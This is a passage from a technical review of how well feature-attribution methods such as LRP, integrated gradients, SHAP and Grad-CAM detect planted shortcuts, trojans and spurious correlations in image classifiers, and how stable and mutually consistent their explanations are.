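The linked networks clearly relied on the logo, since their AUROC fell to 0.79 when it no longer went with dogs.

The attributions should therefore have given the logo more weight in the linked networks than in the unlinked ones. To check, Clark and colleagues divided the average size of the scores on the logo's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the scores on the logo were, on average, twice as large as those across the image. These are the ratios for images with the logo, averaged over cats and dogs.

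| Method | Linked | Unlinked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

An edge detector, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.7. Without the logo, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method. The presence of the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The difference in training between the linked and unlinked networks explained only 2% or 3%. Someone who saw the logo highlighted on one of these maps could hardly tell whether it was a shortcut or a harmless mark.

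The maps may also have missed a relevant region. For a linked network, a missing logo is evidence of a cat, so the empty space at the top of the picture could deserve a high score, but it scored about the same as the rest of the image. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a network could treat "cat" as its default answer and store that in its biases.

### Why bright things score high

Some of the methods multiply by the pixel values, which helps explain the results. The ε-rule with a small ε is close to gradient × input on a ReLU network. Under gradient × input, a pixel with brightness 0.3 and gradient 0.5 scores 0.15. If the logo brightens the pixel to 0.9, its score rises to 0.45, even if the gradient stays the same.

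Clark and colleagues also trained networks on the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. In the example, the pixel's value would now drop from 0.7 to 0.1 when the logo appears, and the gradient would be −0.5, so the size of the score would drop from 0.35 to 0.05. In the experiment, the networks performed as well as before, but the logo now lowered the scores in that area with the ε-rule and Gradient SHAP, as in the example. It still raised them with the αβ-rule and deconvolution, which suggests that those two methods respond more to edges than to brightness.

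In a second study, they linked the overall lightness of a photograph to whether it showed an animal or a vehicle. Networks trained on these photographs learned the link, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link was broken. Again, most methods gave lightness a high score in bright pictures and a low score in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness extra weight in both bright and dark pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the link.

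### How much this says against attributions

The logo affected the unmarked networks, whose AUROC was 0.90 without it, 0.87 when it was on half of each class, and 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs. The last two tests contain the same number of logos, so the further drop suggests that the logo made these networks more likely to predict "cat". If so, a high score for the logo describes their behaviour correctly. The unlinked networks are harder to judge because they performed equally well on all three tests but may still have used the logo as a suppressor.

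The study also ignored the signs of the scores, which could hide a difference between networks. Suppose a linked network gives four logo pixels a score of +1 each, because the logo is evidence for "dog", and an unlinked network gives two of them +1 and the other two −1. The signed totals are 4 and 0, but the unsigned totals are both 4.

Clark and colleagues tested one simple type of network with default settings and didn't include DeepLIFT or RISE. DeepLIFT multiplies by the input's difference from the reference, so with an all-black reference it would probably favour bright pixels too. If covering the logo didn't change the output, RISE shouldn't highlight it, though its grey patches could cause other errors.

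Some of the 2019 results are hard to explain by brightness and edges alone. Both classifiers saw the same photographs containing the tag, but only one classifier's map highlighted it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used LRP on a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. The maps stopped highlighting the flippers, which were still on the screen. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network scoring endlessly by nudging the table, without ever using the flippers.

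A better experiment would compare the attribution scores with how strongly each network depends on the planted feature. *Hide and Seek* (2026) partly does this by training classifiers on sets of images in which the share containing a planted coloured block ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. As classifiers rely more on the block, they do worse on clean images, and the scores for the real content should shrink at the same rate.

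### Planting a whole rule

A watermark is a single feature, but networks often combine several. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) built a test called SMERF, in which they set the whole rule for labelling the images. The images are black squares of 64 × 64 pixels that can contain a letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box. They train a network on the labelled images and check that it classifies every combination of objects almost perfectly.

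Two of their seven rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve more than one object. One of them works like this:

- If the large box is present, answer 1 if the small box is there too, and 0 if it isn't.
- If the large box is absent, answer 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A.

An attribution succeeds on a type of image if more than half of its total score falls on the objects the rule uses for that type. Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, including DeepSHAP, two versions of DeepLIFT and four versions of LRP.

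On the simple rules, most methods did well on average. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule was the only one that succeeded on every type of image with both relevant and irrelevant objects. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation failed on every one of these types. Even the better methods gave some credit to irrelevant objects, and gave them more when the image contained more objects.

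Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only LRP's ε-rule passed on all the images for any of them, and only for "answer 1 if both boxes are present". Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was, so nobody could have worked out the rule from its maps. Scores dropped further when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. Even for simple rules, every method then scored far below the halfway mark on its worst images.

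However, some of these failures depend on what "matters" means. Under the rule above, the answer for an image with the large box and the letter B is 0, because the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant, since the network doesn't need to read the letter. For this rule, 13 of the 15 methods did worst on this type of image.

The exact Shapley values could fail here too. Here are the outputs they depend on:

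| Objects visible | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Not set by the rule |
| Letter B | 1 |
| Large box | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Suppose the network outputs 0 for a blank image. If we add the letter first, the output rises to 1, and adding the box then brings it back to 0. If we add the box first, the output stays at 0 at both steps. The letter's Shapley value is therefore +1/2 and the box's is −1/2. Ignoring signs, each has exactly half of the total, which isn't enough to pass. These values are calculated correctly, since the letter does affect the output when the box is absent, but they measure something different from what the test measures.

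This doesn't excuse the methods' failures on the simple rules, where an irrelevant object never affects the answer. It also wouldn't help a user who assumes the brightest object on the map is the reason for the prediction.

### Planted triggers and brain scans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted *trojans*, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. After training on a small number of doctored images, their ResNet50 classified almost any photograph containing a smiley face as a bullfrog.

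One study ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers and measured how well each attribution map matched the trigger's position. The methods included DeepLIFT, LRP, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, but not RISE. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat the edge detector slightly on average.

This test may be too strict about shape, because it compared the maps pixel by pixel with a solid square. A map with a few bright dots inside the trigger would score poorly even though it marked the right place. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the same results more favourably, saying that most of the methods approximately located the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion tends to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and groups of features.

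Pasted objects usually stand out from their surroundings, which may make methods that respond to edges look more accurate than they are. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided this problem by using brain scans with nothing pasted in. They trained networks on about 45,000 scans to predict measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after adjusting each measurement to be as specific as possible to its structure. When they removed that structure from the scans, the networks' predictions became nearly useless, so the predictive signal was in the intended structure.

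LRP did badly. Under several sets of rules, its maps spread far beyond the right structure, often in patterns on both sides of the brain that a doctor could easily take for a real finding. Grad-CAM often missed the structure altogether. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, although it had failed on SMERF's simplest rules. When Siegel and colleagues ran the same software on ordinary photographs, the order reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad worse. (For photographs they had to assume that the network used the labelled object.)

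Their check on the brain scans shows that the networks needed the right structure, but not that they used nothing else. If a network also used another region to cancel noise, removing the main structure would still ruin its predictions, and LRP should highlight that region too. But SmoothGrad should also highlight such regions, because it is based on the gradient, which responds to them, and its maps of the same networks stayed mostly inside the structure. So noise cancelling probably doesn't explain much of LRP's spread outside it.

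These results make it risky to choose a method based on a benchmark that uses a different kind of data. DeepLIFT's good result on white boxes, for example, is little reason to prefer it for medical scans.

### Confirming a shortcut someone suspects

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for and chose images that contained it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished checking for a suspected shortcut from discovering one that nobody has thought of.

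The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each collection, they planted a signal in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not DeepLIFT, LRP or RISE. To simulate someone who suspects the model relies on the tag, they made attribution maps for images that contained it and compared each map with an ideal one marking only the tag. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images.

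| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Every method pointed to the tag when the network relied on it (first and third rows), but also when it didn't. For the dogs, the gradient matched the ideal map better on the sound network than on the faulty one. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues found four years later. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, as all four methods struggled to reveal it even in networks that relied on it.

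Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to compute attributions for the class it goes with, on images that contain it. This is sensible, but someone who already suspects a particular shortcut hardly needs an attribution map. They can add the shortcut to some images, remove it from others, and count how often the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which of their networks were faulty, and it also settled whether the horse classifier relied on the tag.

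### Finding one nobody suspects

Attributions would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. But an engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut may be looking at ordinary images, in which it doesn't appear. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps did not reliably show that the faulty networks relied on the tag or the stripes.

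They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants learned about possible shortcuts beforehand. These are the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
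|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A good explanation should lead people to reject the faulty model. Only people who had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself, rejected it. People who saw SmoothGrad maps did rate the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions never rated it lower. But a one-point difference could easily be too small to stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

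*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring very different kinds of explanation on the same scale by comparing explanations of faulty models with those of sound ones.

Such comparisons need some idea of how much two sound networks differ. Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They then compared them with 24 networks that had something wrong with them. For each image, they calculated

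anomaly score = average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps / average distance between the normal maps

If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1.2. Each network's scores were averaged over 50 ordinary photographs, and the network counted as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

Ten of the 24 networks had stark faults, most of which visibly lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The maps exposed nearly all the stark faults but did much worse on the 14 networks with subtle ones.

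| Planted fault | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some training images had their class number printed in a corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A hidden trigger causes wrong answers | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One class was missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training images had blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four networks that had learned from printed numbers, although the 50 photographs had no numbers on them. It also detected all four with two other measures of the distance between maps. So a map can sometimes reveal a shortcut that isn't in the picture, if there are a dozen sound networks to compare it with.

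Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. Real networks differ in much more than their random seeds, and for half of the networks with hidden triggers, the trigger appeared in 30% to 50% of the training images. Failing the test is therefore a bad sign for a method, though passing it means little.

In the same study, the task was much easier with photographs that contained the trigger. When the researchers mixed these with ordinary photographs, the four attribution methods gave the triggered ones a higher anomaly score at least 94% of the time. Integrated gradients had missed five of those six networks on ordinary photographs.

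They were surprised that integrated gradients did worst at picking out images with printed numbers, no better than chance, when every training image had carried one. This is probably because photographs without numbers were also unusual inputs for that network, so its maps would look odd with or without a number.

### Searching a whole dataset

People can inspect only a few maps, and a shortcut may affect a small share of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which sorts the LRP maps for a whole class into groups of similar maps. For "horse", it found four groups:

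- maps that highlighted a horse and rider
- maps that highlighted the tag in upright pictures
- maps that highlighted the tag in wide pictures
- maps that highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment

A person then has to look at only a few examples from each group.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to recognise the padding that this produced. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

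*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with an outline of the objects in each picture, and reports that its summaries reveal planted shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses shortcuts that people can't see. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it, so looking at maps one by one is unlikely to help. The paper's method searches for suspicious regions statistically and works with any attribution method.

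*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for unusual attributions in classifiers that read an image and a text together. It measures what share of a prediction depends on the image, the text and their combination, then compares these shares with what is normal for other inputs. A marker planted in the images raised their average share from 40% to 75%, and a planted line of text beginning "Site:" raised the text's share from 41% to 73%. The method flagged every case of the image shortcut and 74% of cases of the text shortcut, with no false alarms. However, each group contained at most 15 inputs, so a larger test could well produce some false alarms.

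All these methods need data in which the shortcut visibly affects the maps. If a network misbehaves only when a smiley face appears and no available image contains one, the maps may look normal. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested seven tools that generate new images, rather than searching existing ones, to try to find whatever triggers a given answer. These tools found more than the attribution methods did, and with less help, but many of the planted triggers were still hard to recognise.

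## How stable are attributions, and do different methods agree?

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a feature and checking whether the method finds it. Someone explaining an ordinary model doesn't know the correct attribution, but they can still check whether the attribution map stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. They can also compare the map with the results of a second method.

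### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and cancelled it in the first layer. If a unit computes w·x + b, changing its bias to b − w·m keeps its weighted sum the same:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later activity stays the same too, and so does the output. (Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two networks receive different numbers.)

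For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) from two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the first pixel is white and the second is black, the output is 2. If we subtract 1 from both pixels and raise the bias from 0 to 3 to compensate, the input becomes (0, −1) and the output is still 2.

| Method | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient × input, LRP's z-rule | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
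| DeepLIFT, reference of zeros | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, black reference | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RISE with zero fill, background removed | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |

The scores change because the reference is all zeros, and 0 stands for black before the shift but white after it. DeepLIFT therefore compares the image first with a black image and then with a white one. Making the second pixel white would raise the output from 2 to 3, so −1 is a correct score for its being black. If the user shifts the reference along with the data, the constant cancels and the scores stay the same.

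Kindermans and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT, but they found the same pattern with integrated gradients on MNIST. A uniform shift in the inputs changed the maps when the baseline was zero, but not when it was the lowest pixel value in the data. Adding a checkerboard pattern changed the maps with the second baseline too, because that baseline no longer corresponded to the original black image. When they added a faint drawing of a cat to the digits, the cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP.

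Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have cancelled the pattern's effect. References drawn from the training data, as in DeepSHAP, include any such pattern automatically. LRP's z-rule has no reference to adjust, but the zᴮ-rule passes the test if the user also shifts the lowest and highest pixel values it uses.

These failures therefore result more from carelessly chosen references than from the methods. They are still a practical risk. Anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar error could go unnoticed in audio or text.

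### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imperceptibly altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They compared the attribution maps before and after the changes, using the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

Random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels changed which pixels scored highest. With each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so a user looking only at which regions scored highly might not have noticed.

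Deliberately chosen changes altered the attributions much more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above it, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to mislead.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that someone can alter an image so that its attribution map resembles one they have chosen. For instance, they made the map for a photograph of a dog resemble one for a cat. This worked with all six methods they tried, including LRP with the z⁺-rule. In their main experiment, with 100 photographs per method, the predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that people can also build models that produce misleading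 attributions.

### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network itself is fragile, rather than the attribution methods. They say the gradient is correct both before and after the image changes.

A model that outputs the larger of two numbers shows what they mean. We can build it as y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and use a baseline of zeros. The output is 1.01 at both of these inputs:

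| Method | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | 0, 1.01 | 1.01, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0, 1.01 | 1.01, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| RISE | 1.005, 1.01 | 1.01, 1.005 |

The gradient is correct in both cases, because only the larger number affects the output. But the Shapley values explain the output of 1.01 better, because they show that the two inputs are almost tied.

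Dombrowski and colleagues explain the jumps geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In the example, the inputs with an output of 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a corner, and our two inputs lie on either side of that corner.

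They therefore propose rounding off the corners while computing the explanation, by replacing each ReLU with

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

A lower β makes the function smoother, and they prove that it also lowers the limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn. In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps for every method. With β = 1, the gradient in our example is about (0.50, 0.50) at both inputs. But the smoothed model outputs 1.70 there instead of 1.01, so the stable explanation is of a noticeably different function.

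Masking methods have a guarantee without any smoothing. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that when hidden features are replaced with baseline values,

change in the scores ≤ L × h × change in the input

where L limits how steeply the model's output can change, and h depends on how the method turns outputs into scores. If the fill depends on the visible features, the limit is higher, because the fill can change too. These scores can change sharply only if the model's output can. For a deep network, though, L may be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

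The limit also leaves out sampling noise, which comes from the method itself, since RISE and LIME can give different scores for the same image and model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats each score as a distribution and works out how far down the ranking the order is reliable. If three features score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.49, and each score varies by 0.03 between runs, only the first place is reliable.

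Stability is harder to judge when an altered image leads to the same prediction through different hidden units, because the explanation arguably should change too. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal activity. This is a fairer test of the method, but a doctor using the map to decide where to take a biopsy would still worry if the map changed.

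### Comparing maps only when the prediction holds

If a change to an image alters the prediction, the explanation should change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compared two images' attribution maps only if the model predicted the same class for both. They applied five everyday changes to about 70,000 images and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same.

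| Change | Predictions that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation by 15° | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
| Brightening by half | 0.8% |
| Shift of 20 pixels | 0.1% |

Without this filter, most comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions. But these rates are weak evidence about normal use, because the networks still had their 1,000 ImageNet classes for the CIFAR-10 images and a new, apparently untrained final layer for the COCO photographs.

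The reported rates also conflict. The rates by dataset are 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, which average about 35%. The rates in the table average about 13%, although both sets of rates supposedly cover the same tests.

The ImageNet scores are the most useful, because the networks were trained for that task. The benchmark uses three measures: structural similarity (SSIM), rank correlation, and the overlap between the two sets of 100 highest scores. It rescales rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. On the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship, the results are:

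| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. Much of this stability probably comes from its coarse maps, which start as a 7 × 7 grid on some networks and blur out small differences. A method that highlighted the same central area in every image would get a perfect stability score, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that stability doesn't imply faithfulness.

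They also conclude that geometric changes, such as rotation, disturb attributions more than noise or brightness does. However, a correct map should rotate with the image, and they describe no step that rotates the map back before the comparison. Some of the instability they measured may therefore be correct behaviour. The study didn't include DeepLIFT, LRP or RISE, so its results don't show how those methods would rank.

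### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the scores weren't comparable between methods.

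Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a lender refused a loan:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5 | 0.6 |
| Income | −4 | −0.3 |
| Age | 2 | −0.5 |
| Savings | −1 | −0.1 |

Both methods have the same top three features by size, but income and age swap places. The first four measures below use only these three features, and the last two use all four.

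| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings | 0.8 |

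So the same two explanations can agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. Feature agreement was relatively high on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants and scores for their risk of reoffending. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the measure compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. On news text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

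The results for photographs varied the most. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related and here used the same superpixels, so their agreement is not surprising. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were compared on individual pixels, where noise matters much more.

### How practitioners choose

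Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, some of them from universities, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient × input 7% of the time.

Participants' most common reasons for choosing one method over another were that it had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the model. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations and could hide a real problem. For example, one participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which might be a sign of bias. Someone who chose the more sensible-looking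 explanation would have missed that sign.

According to the paper's summary, in 86% of responses participants either used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no idea how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, though faithfulness measures often disagree as well.

### What disagreement proves

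Two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different things, as the gradient and gradient × input did when they ranked the two investments in opposite orders.

The COMPAS results show the same division. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which measure contributions. But the two pairs disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because the methods then make different mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but methods that measure different things can also disagree without making any mistakes.

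Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out other causes before reporting that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, such as pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by running it with a larger budget.

Even with the same baseline and no sampling error, two methods may disagree because they divide shared credit differently, as integrated gradients and Shapley values did for min(x₁, x₂). A disagreement is clear evidence of error only when both methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity.

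Methods within one family can also disagree. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, masked parts of radar images to explain a network that detects floods. Changing the size and shape of the patches, or what replaced them, sometimes produced contradictory maps. Calm water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with dark pixels might add evidence of a flood. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite a 2025 study of masking methods like RISE, in which the choice of segments and sampling could matter more than the formula that turned the outputs into scores.

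How much the methods disagree also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more about them. This might make explanations less confusing for users, but greater agreement wouldn't show that the explanations had become more accurate.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their attributions are right if the methods share the same flaw. For example, the gradient, gradient × input, LRP's z-rule and leave-one-out all misleadingly gave both smoke detectors a score of 0.
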